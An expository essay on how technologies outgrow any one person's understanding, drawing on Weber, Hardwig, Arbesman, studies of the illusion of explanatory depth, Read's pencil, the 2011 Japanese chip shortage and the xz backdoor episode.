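# How technology outgrew any one person's understanding before AI, and what AI adds

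## What it means that nobody understands a technology

Most people cannot explain how the technologies they use work, and for many of those technologies no single person could give a complete explanation. This was already true before computers. In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture on academic careers, the German sociologist Max Weber remarked that a streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets into motion. The passenger doesn't need to know, because he can "count" on the car and he acts on that expectation.

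Weber thought people in preindustrial societies knew far more about their own tools than his audience knew about theirs, so science and technology had not left individuals better informed about the conditions they lived under. But people had come to believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time", and that no mysterious forces were at work. He called this change disenchantment. The belief is true of streetcars, because somebody at the works can explain the motor, and that is part of why the passenger's ignorance does no harm.

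Weber's other example in the same passage is money. He bet that if there were economists in the hall, almost every one of them would explain differently why it sometimes buys more and sometimes less. Shoppers use money without understanding it, just as passengers ride without understanding the motor. A passenger could learn how the motor works by asking an expert, but a shopper who asked economists about money would still not know which answer was right.

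### Using, predicting, repairing and explaining

People use the word "understand" for several different abilities. Using a technology requires knowing its controls. Predicting what it will do requires knowing how it behaves, which a car passenger can learn by riding. Repairing it requires knowing which part to change, so a mechanic can fix a stalling car by rebuilding the carburetor without knowing the chemistry of combustion. Explaining it requires knowing why it behaves as it does and what would make it behave differently. People tend to overestimate their ability to explain how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

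A person can have one of these abilities and lack the next. Newton's law of gravity explained both the fall of a stone and the motion of the planets, but Newton admitted that he did not know the source of gravity itself, as Alexander recalls in *The Rise of the Kluges* (2016). Followers of Descartes, who had wanted a science that left nothing unexplained, accused him of bringing back magical powers. An explanation may therefore be good at one level and absent at the level below.

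Programmers can understand how a computer program works without being able to predict what it will do. They know the rules by which each step follows from the one before, but they may still have to run the program to find out the result. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that prediction and understanding have recently become more separate. According to the institute's summary of his argument, scientific instruments such as telescopes and mathematical models used to deepen people's understanding, whereas neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) often predict well in ways that people cannot follow.

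### Five conditions under one phrase

Someone who says that nobody understands a technology may have any of five conditions in mind.

1. Distributed understanding: someone understands every part of the system, but no one person understands the whole. An experiment in particle physics needs equipment builders, data analysts and theorists, who mostly could not do one another's work.
2. Lost understanding: someone once understood the system, and the knowledge left with the people who held it. A payroll program can go on running after the last of its programmers has retired.
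3. A system too costly to check: anyone may look inside, but a full inspection would take more time or money than anyone will spend. Wikipedia is open to all, and it is too large and changes too fast for any one contributor to read, as the computer scientist Danny Hillis notes in *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (2016).
4. Unforeseen interactions: each part does its own job, and the parts together do something that nobody planned. Outside experts who examined Toyota's software for a lawsuit over runaway cars blamed at least some of the deaths on pieces of software interacting unpredictably, according to Alexander.
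5. A missing explanation: the thing works reliably although nobody yet knows why. Hillis describes simulated walking machines, bred on a computer by repeated mutation and selection, that exploited a rounding error in its arithmetic unit; the programmers had not known that the error existed.

In practice, these cases differ in what a person would have to do to find out how the technology works. When understanding is distributed, they can ask experts, though they may need several and have to work out who they are. When the understanding has been lost, someone has to work it out again from the machine or program and any surviving documents. That is slow, but there is at least reason to think a person can do it, since a person once understood it. When a system is too costly to check, its owner can pay for the full inspection, or check a sample and accept the risk in the rest.

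Asking works badly against unforeseen interactions, because each specialist can give a correct answer about one part while the trouble lies in none of them. Alexander contrasts the Toyota case with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A committee traced that disaster to the O-rings, seals that had lost their flexibility in cold weather, and so to one component with one defect. On the experts' account of the Toyota deaths there was no such component to find. (Theirs was an opinion given in a lawsuit, and Alexander reports it at second hand, so it serves better as an illustration than as a settled finding about the cars.)

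When nobody has ever known how a technology works, asking people or paying someone to inspect the existing records won't produce an explanation. Only research can, and it may take decades or fail. People often keep using the technology in the meantime, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls running up intellectual debt.

A system can be in several of these conditions at once, and it can move between them. When researchers find a missing explanation, it becomes something that specialists know. That understanding can then be lost if those specialists retire.

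### Taking an expert's word

In an advanced society, understanding is ordinarily spread across many people. This depends on a division of cognitive labor, in which different people hold different parts of the knowledge that a society or project uses and rely on one another for the rest. Weber said that science had entered a phase of specialization that would never end, and that only a strict specialist could hope to achieve anything lasting in it. Relying on specialists raises a philosophical puzzle, because it means believing many things one has not checked, and Kant had made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error.

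The American philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that taking an expert's word is often rational. In his example, person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reason to think that A carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig held that B then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or follow A's reasoning. He himself believed that relativity physics was correct, though he could not read the books and articles that supported the belief. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

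Hardwig also argued that rationality usually requires a layman to defer to experts, and doesn't merely allow it. Someone who insisted on thinking independently about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right people. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then has to trust those doctors too. Hardwig thought a layman could refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief where possible. Hardwig also granted that even a careful layman will sometimes believe a false claim to expertise.

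Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups, which went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result called for it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

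Other philosophers have tried to account for our dependence on experts without the paradox. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's premise that the trusting layman has no evidence for what he believes, and argues that relying on experts is important even without that premise. Hardwig had anticipated a version of this objection, and replied that most of his argument would stand as long as the layman's reasons depended on the expert's.

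Hardwig notes early in his paper that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. When understanding is distributed, the chain does end this way, though it may end with several people. When understanding has been lost, the chain leads to someone who has left, and when a full check is impractical, it leads to an expert who has not looked. If nobody foresaw an interaction, or nobody has found the explanation, there is no one with the evidence for the chain to reach. An expert can still vouch that a thing works, since trials and long use are evidence for that, but he cannot vouch for a reason that nobody has discovered. Hardwig's argument therefore justifies a good deal of trust by Weber's passenger, but much less by someone who asks an engineer whether two systems will ever interfere with each other when no one has studied the question.

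### The claim that technology has outgrown its makers

In *Overcomplicated: Technology at the Limits of Comprehension* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argues that much of modern technology, from the electrical grid to dating sites, now consists of "kluges", cobbled-together messes that no one, not even an expert, can fully understand or control. According to Alexander's summary, Arbesman says these systems grow by accretion. Builders keep adding features and layers, connect the system to other systems, and provide for a growing number of "edge cases", rare events that hardly affect overall performance but that the system must still handle. Simplifying the result is almost impossible.

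Arbesman takes his name for this state, the Entanglement, from Hillis, who was using it by October 2011. *The Era of Entanglement* (2012), a blog post with a video of a conversation from that month, reports that Hillis compared people's relation to the technology around them with their relation to a jungle. Five years later, Hillis developed the idea at more length. He argued that the Enlightenment taught people to master nature by taking it apart into causes and effects. Computers were the purest product of that approach, and with them people began to build systems whose behavior "grew beyond our own understanding". Hillis also gives a reason why taking things apart should fail for some of these systems. An engineer assigns each component a job, so it makes sense to ask what a given line of code is for. That question may have no good answer for a program made by mutation and selection, which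 keep whatever works.

Arbesman wants people to study technology as biologists study living things, by experiment and patient observation, without expecting to reduce it to a formula. In *Tech's Not Our God or Our Devil* (2016), adapted from his book, he recommends growing comfortable with systems that people will never completely understand, and describes himself as ultimately hopeful. The philosopher Alva Noë found Arbesman's diagnosis plausible but wondered, in NPR Illinois' *Welcome To The Entanglement* (2016), whether this kind of modesty would be enough.

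A simpler response is that none of this is new. No one person built a cathedral or ran a railway alone. Tanglao (2026), in *Since the world wide phone system nobody knows how the whole system works*, dates the condition to the analog telephone network and "probably long before that". An information-technology worker, replying to an early version of Arbesman's argument in the magazine *Aeon*, wrote that he was always surprised when people suddenly noticed how complicated systems had become (SelfAwarePatterns, *Is our tech making the world too complex?*, 2014). Hochstein (2026), in *The Demon of the Gaps*, points out that software engineers split a system into components with well-defined interfaces, the stated rules for how one part may use another, so that no individual has to understand all of it. People have also long built things without being able to explain why they worked. The masons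 of the Gothic cathedrals, working centuries before Newton, had no theory of mechanics to explain why a vault stood up.

Arbesman's answer, quoted in *Arbesman insightful, cautionary* (2016), a newspaper review, is that technological complexity has grown for a long time but has now reached a "tipping point", because computer hardware and software are so much more complex than anything before them. As it stands, this is an argument from size, which does not settle the matter, since a program of several million lines may only be a very large case of distributed understanding. It also matters how strictly we read the word "fully". The publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Overcomplicated*, says that the experts at Apple and Toyota do not understand their own software, "not perfectly, anyway", but the people who built railways surely did not understand them perfectly either.

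In a passage of the *Aeon* essay that SelfAwarePatterns quotes, Arbesman distinguished more sharply between a system that is harder for experts to maintain and one that is "no longer completely understandable". One way to test the difference is to imagine everyone who works on the system in one room. A railway's engineers, signalmen and timetable clerks could presumably explain together why a train was late. For Arbesman's thesis to hold, there must be systems that their makers could not explain even together, with time to think and the records available. This may be true of some technologies and not others, and it may be true of a system's rare failures but not its daily operation.

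## What people know about the devices they use

Weber described passengers who could not explain how a streetcar moves, but he did not measure what they knew or how much they thought they knew. Psychologists have since tried to measure both. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood zippers, toilets and other everyday devices, and then asked them to explain how some of the devices worked. After trying, people rated their own understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

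### Rating, explaining and rating again

The experimenters first taught participants to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 (very little) to 7 (very thorough). According to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they used a crossbow as the example, with pictures and sample explanations to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same illusion, describes how participants then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of them worked. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants' ratings dropped after they wrote their own explanations, so they realized they had overrated themselves without the expert's help.

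Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, used a version of this procedure with 50 people who explained devices and 49 who explained mental disorders, all recruited online. Across the two groups, the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03, and it fell further for devices than for disorders. The initial average was a little below the middle of the scale, so on average people had not claimed a thorough understanding, but they had still overestimated how well they could explain things.

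Rozenblit and Keil also asked people to rate their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of procedures such as cooking pasta, and of movie plots. These ratings fell little or not at all. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about these kinds of knowledge than about explanations. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion was not general overconfidence, since a person who overrates everything should also overrate their knowledge of capitals and recipes. One likely reason is that people can test whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it as they rate their knowledge, but they rarely work through the whole mechanism of a lock before rating how well they understand it.

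Wilson mentions a statistical alternative to this explanation, regression to the mean. Extreme ratings tend to contain some error, so a person who gives one will usually give a less extreme rating the next time. But regression should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it cannot easily explain why a whole group's average falls.

Devices may be especially likely to produce the illusion because many of their parts are visible, and people may mistake seeing the parts for knowing how each one affects the next. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people may also confuse being able to operate a device with understanding its mechanism. Ordinary English encourages this confusion because "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which buttons to press,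 not how short-range radio works.

### Where the chain goes on a bicycle

A fall in self-ratings shows that people have become less confident, but not what they knew to begin with. Lawson, in *The science of cycology* (2006), tested knowledge directly. She gave people in Liverpool an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Because mistakes might only reflect poor drawing, she also asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. She counted only errors that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. A common one was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

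| Group | People | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16% | 12% |

Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all of them had learned to ride and almost half owned a bicycle. The hint to think about function did not help, and the second group did worse than the first. Lawson attributed this largely to the second group's higher proportion of women, who made about three times as many errors as men in both groups. She could not fully explain the gap between men and women, though the men reported having repaired bicycles more often.

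Lawson also asked people to rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale before and after the tasks. The average fell from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, changes too small to be statistically significant. People who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the correlation was weak. Somebody who draws the chain around the front wheel may not notice the mistake, and so has no reason to lower their rating. A drop in ratings can therefore understate how little people know.

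The last row of the table suggests why this ignorance does cyclists so little harm. With a bicycle in view, non-experts did about as well as the experts because they could look at the chain instead of remembering it. People who ride or own a bicycle usually have it in front of them when the question comes up. Keil (2003) argues more generally in *Folkscience* that people get by on a rough framework of expectations about how things behave, together with some skill at judging who else knows the details. A full causal model of every household object would take up a good deal of a person's limited memory. Looking works well for a bicycle because its mechanism is on the outside, but a phone's owner can learn almost nothing about what happens inside it by looking at the case.

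### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

People who cannot look for themselves can ask someone else, or at least believe they can. The cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach make this central to their explanation of the illusion. On their "community of knowledge" account, people draw on what others know so routinely that they do not keep track of where their own knowledge ends. Wilson gives the example of oxygen. Almost everyone would claim to know that humans need it to live, but only a small fraction could explain why.

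On this account, people carry markers for knowledge that others hold, such as the fact that plumbers understand toilets, and mistake the marker for the knowledge itself. This mistake is a by-product of the division of cognitive labor. Unlike the idea that people are vain about their abilities, the account predicts that confidence will rise and fall with what *other* people know.

Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested that prediction in 2016 using invented natural phenomena, so that no participant could already know anything about them. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not, although neither description explained it. The increase disappeared when participants read that the scientists' explanation was secret. Other people's knowledge seems to raise people's confidence in their own understanding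 only if they think they could access it.

Weber's passenger believed only that he *could* learn how the streetcar worked. Sloman and Rabb's results suggest that believing this about a device leads people to feel that they already partly understand it.

Zeveney and Marsh chose mental disorders as a further test because psychiatry has many experts but no agreed explanation of how most disorders arise. Participants recognized this, rating society's understanding of disorders at 3.55 out of 7, against 4.42 for devices. The illusion was also smaller for disorders, as the community account predicts. But participants had rated their own understanding of disorders lower from the start, so those ratings had less room to fall. People who thought society understood a subject well also tended to rate their own understanding highly, and this correlation was at least as strong after they had tried to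 explain the subject. If borrowed knowledge inflates the first rating and explaining removes the inflation, the correlation should have weakened. Zeveney and Marsh note that they asked about society's understanding only after participants had finished explaining, which may have affected the answers.

The illusion can matter when people decide whom to believe. Hardwig argued that a layman should defer to experts, but someone who feels he already understands a subject has less reason to do so. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) asked Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off", showed them a spread of opinion, and asked again. People moved toward the consensus by about the same amount whether it came from professional economists or from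 the general public. More than half said they trusted economists on such questions, but that trust made no measurable difference. But after people had tried to explain how the issue worked, the economists' view moved them more than the public's did.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting one's knowledge of snow

In the same studies, economists also gained influence over people who had tried to explain something unrelated to economics, such as how a helicopter takes off. According to the usual account of the illusion, this should not happen. On that account, a person who tries to explain a zipper discovers particular gaps in his knowledge, such as not knowing what the slider does to the teeth, and these have nothing to do with trade with China.

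In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for both the device they had explained and the other five. For example, people who had explained how a piano makes a sound became less sure that they understood speedometers.

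A second experiment, with 327 people, added a comparison group who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of the people who had explained something. So part of the drop comes from being asked the same question twice. Participants may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was too high, or may have had longer to think. Explaining still lowered the ratings more than copying did, but the difference was barely significant for the device people had explained, which each person rated only once, against five ratings for unexplained devices. In the third experiment, 264 people showed the same pattern across devices, natural phenomena and questions of policy.

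In other studies, ratings have not always fallen when participants explained nothing. Zeveney and Marsh asked some participants to explain mental disorders and others to list the disorders' characteristics. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but barely changed among those who listed, going from 2.97 to 3.02. Together with the copying results, this makes it likely that explaining itself lowers ratings, and that studies without a comparison group have somewhat overstated the effect.

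The effect of asking people to explain something is less clear than it was before 2023. Meyers and colleagues consider two possibilities. People may have a separate illusion of understanding about each subject, and failing to explain one may make them doubt the others. Or they may only be overconfident in general, and any failed explanation reduces that confidence. To find the limits of the effect, they suggest asking people to explain a procedure, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies, because the illusion had not seemed to extend to procedures.

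If someone rates his understanding of snow lower after explaining a zipper, he hasn't found a gap in his knowledge of snow, because he hasn't looked for one. The lower rating may still be sensible. Someone who finds that he was wrong about zippers has learned that his feeling of understanding is unreliable, and he relied on the same feeling to rate snow. One of Lawson's participants commented that the drawing task had revealed how little they knew about "things", not just about bicycles.

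Wilson objected to the way Meyers and colleagues collected the second ratings. Participants made them all on one page after a single explanation, which encouraged them to compare the items. In her own experiment, people explained six of twelve devices. She expected their ratings to drop less for the six they had not explained, but those ratings dropped more. An earlier doctoral dissertation that she discusses had found the opposite. The general loss of confidence therefore seems fairly well established, but the extra loss for the explained device does not. That extra loss is what should appear if explaining a device reveals specific gaps in understanding. Lawson's drawings do show that people have such gaps, without relying on self-ratings.

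### Search engines and chatbots

If access to knowledge makes people feel knowledgeable, a device that puts most published knowledge within reach should do so more than a neighbor or a library. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had some participants search the internet for explanations of one set of phenomena. Zeveney and Marsh report that these participants then became more confident that they could explain a different set, which they had not looked up. Their extra confidence was not based on new knowledge, because they could not have learned those explanations from the search.

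*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends this to AI. It argues that people may mistake what they could find out by asking for what they already understand, and that the effect could grow if they overestimate the source's knowledge or take a shallow explanation for a deep one. The argument is plausible, but the search experiment does not establish it for chatbots. Someone who reads a chatbot's clear explanation may understand the subject better afterwards, in which case a higher rating of their own understanding would be correct. To show that the chatbot had inflated the rating, an experimenter would have to test what the person could explain unaided. Programmers who use AI to write code would need the same test.

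### Users and engineers

Most of the people in these experiments were students, members of the public or paid online participants, and they had no responsibility for the devices they rated. Researchers have also reported the illusion in experts, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that scientists may be subject to it in their own work. But an engineer who maintains a system is corrected in a way that a survey participant isn't, because a repair based on a wrong idea of the mechanism will often fail.

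The choice of devices also limits the results. An expert can explain a zipper or a lock completely on a page. When a participant overrates his grasp of a lock, a locksmith still understands it. Lawson's experts were keen cyclists, not bicycle designers, and even they were tested on a machine with only a handful of visible parts. To find out how well engineers understand a large program or power grid they are responsible for, and whether they know where their understanding stops, researchers have to study those engineers and their systems.

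## Supply chains that no firm can see to the end

Even a locksmith who understands a lock completely could not make one starting from ore. He buys the metal, and the people who smelted it used furnaces that others had built. Leonard Read's well-known essay *I, Pencil* (1958), written in the voice of a pencil, makes this point about an even simpler object. Read had founded the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization.

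### What nobody knows about a pencil

The wood in Read's pencil is cedar from Northern California and Oregon. Loggers fell it with saws and haul it with trucks and rope, so they depend on steelmakers and hemp growers. A mill in San Leandro, California, cuts the logs into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, then dries, tints and waxes them. At the pencil factory, one machine cuts eight grooves into each slat. Another lays leads in every other slat and glues a second slat on top. The factory then carves pencils from each glued pair.

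A pencil's "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi and baked for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The brass band around the eraser requires people who can mine zinc and copper and people who can turn them into shiny sheet. The eraser contains rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy.

Read concluded that "not a single person" on earth knows how to make a pencil. He meant that nobody could supply everything the factory uses, including the saws and the electricity for the mill, even though its workers knew how to turn slats, graphite and brass into pencils. He counted even the people who grew the loggers' coffee, though he admitted that some readers would find this extreme. But somebody knows how to do each step, so the pencil is a case of distributed understanding.

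Read also claimed that nobody directs all this work. The president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the know-how, and some of the people involved have never seen a pencil. They work in exchange for things they want. Read concluded that governments should leave such people alone, and he thought private firms could deliver the mail. But the mail is an awkward example for him, because by his own account no individual knew enough to deliver a nation's mail, and a government post office delivered it anyway. Scattered know-how therefore doesn't prove that nobody can be in charge. There is still the question of how people who know nothing of one another's work fit it together, which Read called a mystery.

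### Acting on a price

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, had already offered an explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. He thought a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but that an economy also depends on knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change constantly, and statisticians leave them out when they lump different cases together.

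His example was tin. Suppose that a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin then buy less of it or switch to a substitute. The substitute becomes scarcer too, so its users cut back. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin or its products more sparingly, although perhaps only a handful know what happened. The rest don't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose.

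Hardwig's layman at least knows which expert he trusts, but a firm that buys tin can respond correctly to a mine closing without ever having heard of the mine.

Hayek did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he said that prices work less well for this purpose when they are rigid. He also noted that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". This requires a B who can make what A made. A buyer can learn from a price that something has become scarce, but the price is a poor guide to whether two competing suppliers rely on the same factory.

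### One chip factory and several carmakers

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's northeast coast. Toyota closed all its Japanese plants for two weeks, although most of its assembly plants were in other regions and had escaped damage. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, explains that the company was short of parts and did not at first know which ones would run short. Toyota took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013) reports 659 cases of suppliers in serious trouble.

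Carmakers sort their suppliers into tiers. A first-tier supplier sells directly to the carmaker, a second-tier supplier sells to the first tier, and so on toward raw materials. Toyota worked closely with its first tier, which was supposed to manage the next tier in the same way. According to Matsuo, Toyota knew what was available as far as the second tier but generally did not track companies beyond it.

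One of the most serious shortages was of microcontrollers, small programmable computers on a chip. A car contained about 50 or more, which controlled functions such as fuel injection. Toyota bought its electronic control systems from several first-tier suppliers, and had reduced the share supplied by the largest, Denso, from 74% in 1992 to 44% in 2007. After the earthquake it turned out that all of these suppliers bought the same microcontrollers from one company, Renesas Electronics, which made them at one plant, Naka. Honda also had three suppliers that all depended on Naka.

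Buying from several suppliers protects a carmaker only if they are likely to fail at different times. If it splits its orders equally among three suppliers and one has a fire, it loses a third of its deliveries. But if all three need a chip from the same plant and that plant stops, the carmaker can lose all its deliveries.

Matsuo compares how many cars the companies made in Japan with their output in the same month a year earlier:

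| Month in 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% |
| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% |

He suggests that the shared dependence on Naka may explain why Toyota and Honda recovered more slowly than Nissan. The table can't establish this, because other parts were missing too. Toyota was still short of 150 items in April and 30 in May.

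It is also unclear how many people were surprised. Renesas may have been four or five steps removed from Toyota, but Matsuo finds it hard to imagine that nobody at Toyota had noticed the dependence, and he assumes that at least Denso had. This is his inference, though he knew the industry well and until 2010 had advised the firms that became Renesas. If he is right, some people knew about the risk and their companies did not remove it.

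### Why nobody could step in

Toyota had reason to think it could cope with losing a supplier. In 1997 a fire stopped a plant belonging to Aisin Seiki, which made 80 to 90 percent of several of Toyota's brake parts. Most of Toyota's assembly lines stopped for three days, but other suppliers quickly began making the parts, and production was close to normal within six days. Toyota then decided to stay with a single supplier, because a second would have cost too much. The other suppliers had stepped in for Aisin Seiki much as Hayek described, although through long-standing relationships more than through a rise in the price of brake parts.

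Replacing the microcontrollers was much harder, for two main reasons that Matsuo gives. Carmakers demanded fewer than about one defective chip in a million, compared with about 200 in a million for consumer electronics, and few companies could meet that standard. The buyers had also written software for a particular chip. Even if they rewrote it for a competitor's chip, that chip might respond at a different speed, and engineers would have to make delicate adjustments to keep the car safe. Carmakers and their suppliers also usually certified individual production lines, so Renesas could not simply move the work to another of its own plants.

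A higher price could do little about this in the short run. A firm that uses tin can often manage with somewhat less, but a carmaker can't leave out the chip that controls fuel injection. A competitor might develop a replacement if the price were high enough, but not in time for cars due that month.

Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production at its Naka plant, and about two more before it could ship finished chips. Carmakers, electronics companies, builders and others sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help. They worked around the clock, and the plant resumed partial production on June 1.

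WardsAuto reports on another such plant, a Merck factory near Fukushima that was the only source of Xirallic, a pigment in glossy paints used by Volkswagen, BMW, Ford and Toyota. Merck could not reopen it until early May.

### Measuring how far the damage spread

These cases show how a shortage can spread, but not how much it cost the whole economy. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) estimated that cost using records from a Japanese credit reporting agency, in which each firm had named up to 24 suppliers and 24 customers. The economists added links that only the other firm had reported, so a large firm could have thousands. The resulting map of trading links covered some 750,000 firms and combined what each knew about its own partners.

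The map recorded which firms supplied which others, but not what they sold or how much. It also located firms by their headquarters, not their plants. Someone could have used such a map to find that two suppliers both bought from Renesas, but not that the chips came from Naka.

The economists counted a firm as directly hit by the disaster if its headquarters were in one of the 41 municipalities that the government had designated as severely affected or had restricted because of the Fukushima nuclear accident. They found 20,861 such firms and sorted other firms by the number of links to the nearest one. A direct customer was one link downstream, that customer's customer was two, and suppliers were counted the same way upstream. They then compared firms up to four links away with firms at least five links away. They left out every firm with headquarters in the four prefectures around the disaster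 area, since the earthquake might have harmed those firms directly.

In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of the firms it hit than in the comparison group. It was 2.8 points lower among those customers' own customers, and 2.1 points lower among customers four links away. Suppliers also grew more slowly because they had lost buyers, by 3.1 points at one link and 1.0 at four. There had been no significant differences the year before.

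The pattern also appeared in western Japan, where the electricity supply had held up, which suggests that power shortages did not cause it. It largely disappeared when the economists replaced the real trading links with random ones. The loss at one link was smaller, at 2.3 points, among single-plant firms, which had no other plant in the disaster area, so the main estimates may include some direct damage.

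This comparison doesn't give a national total, because the comparison firms may have lost sales too. Carvalho and colleagues therefore built a model of an economy in which firms combine labor and capital with goods bought from one another. They estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that it would have lowered growth by 0.21 points without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. On these estimates, more than half of the loss came through those links, although the four prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output.

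These figures do not measure the cost of the chip shortage. The study does not count Naka as part of the disaster area because it is in Ibaraki, outside the four prefectures. The model also suggests that firms could, to a limited extent, replace one purchased input with another over the year. Carmakers waiting for microcontrollers were much less able to do so.

### A volunteer behind the world's servers

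Software has supply chains too. Programmers build on code that strangers have published, usually through an interface and without reading the code itself. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, which anyone may inspect and reuse.

One such component is xz, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and programmers came to use it widely, including for the core of the Linux operating system. Linux runs on virtually all publicly accessible internet servers, according to The Economist's *A stealth attack came close to compromising the world’s computers*. A company that runs a server chooses a version of Linux, and the people who assemble that version choose to include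 xz, which Collin worked on alone for years.

In June 2022, after strangers complained on a mailing list about his slow progress, Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Some of the complainants were probably invented to make him share control, since their email addresses appear nowhere else. He did share it with Jia Tan, a contributor who had been sending useful improvements since the previous autumn. Tan published his first release of xz in March 2023.

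In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases containing a backdoor, a hidden way to break into other people's computers. Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Tan had created and signed both. Reporters could not identify Tan, and many people who examined his work suspected that an intelligence service was behind it, according to Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024).

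By late March the bad releases had reached development editions of Debian and Fedora, two major versions of Linux, but not most working servers. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was running performance tests when he noticed that logging in to a remote machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on March 29. He wrote that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences", and that people couldn't count on such luck again.

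The people who assembled Debian and Fedora knew they were including xz, so a complete list of suppliers would not have revealed the danger. They would have needed to know that an exhausted volunteer had given control to a dishonest stranger. Many people could have examined the releases, but each had reason to hope that someone else had.

### Finding the suppliers in advance

After the earthquake, Matsuo recommended that manufacturers keep a database of suppliers in every tier. Renesas also lacked this information about its own suppliers. According to ASIS International's *planning for disaster* (2012), it planned to find out who supplied its suppliers and whether those companies were healthy, and to line up alternatives for its raw materials. These plans don't show how many tiers Renesas eventually managed to see.

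Even when a firm knows where a part is made, there may be no other plant that can make it. Renesas sold about 100,000 different products, compared with about 40,000 at foreign competitors of similar size, and many of its products sold too little to justify a second production line. Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* describes how the company responded by telling customers which of three kinds of protection each chip had. It would make some chips at several plants, get an alternate plant approved in advance for others, and hold a stock of those that used older processes. Customers could then see how exposed they were without mapping Renesas's factories themselves.

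Governments also took up the problem. In 2012 the United States published a National Strategy for Global Supply Chain Security, on the premise that trade links can spread a local disruption widely. Reuters reported that after the xz attack, the US cybersecurity agency urged companies to contribute to the open-source projects they relied on, as well as vet the code.

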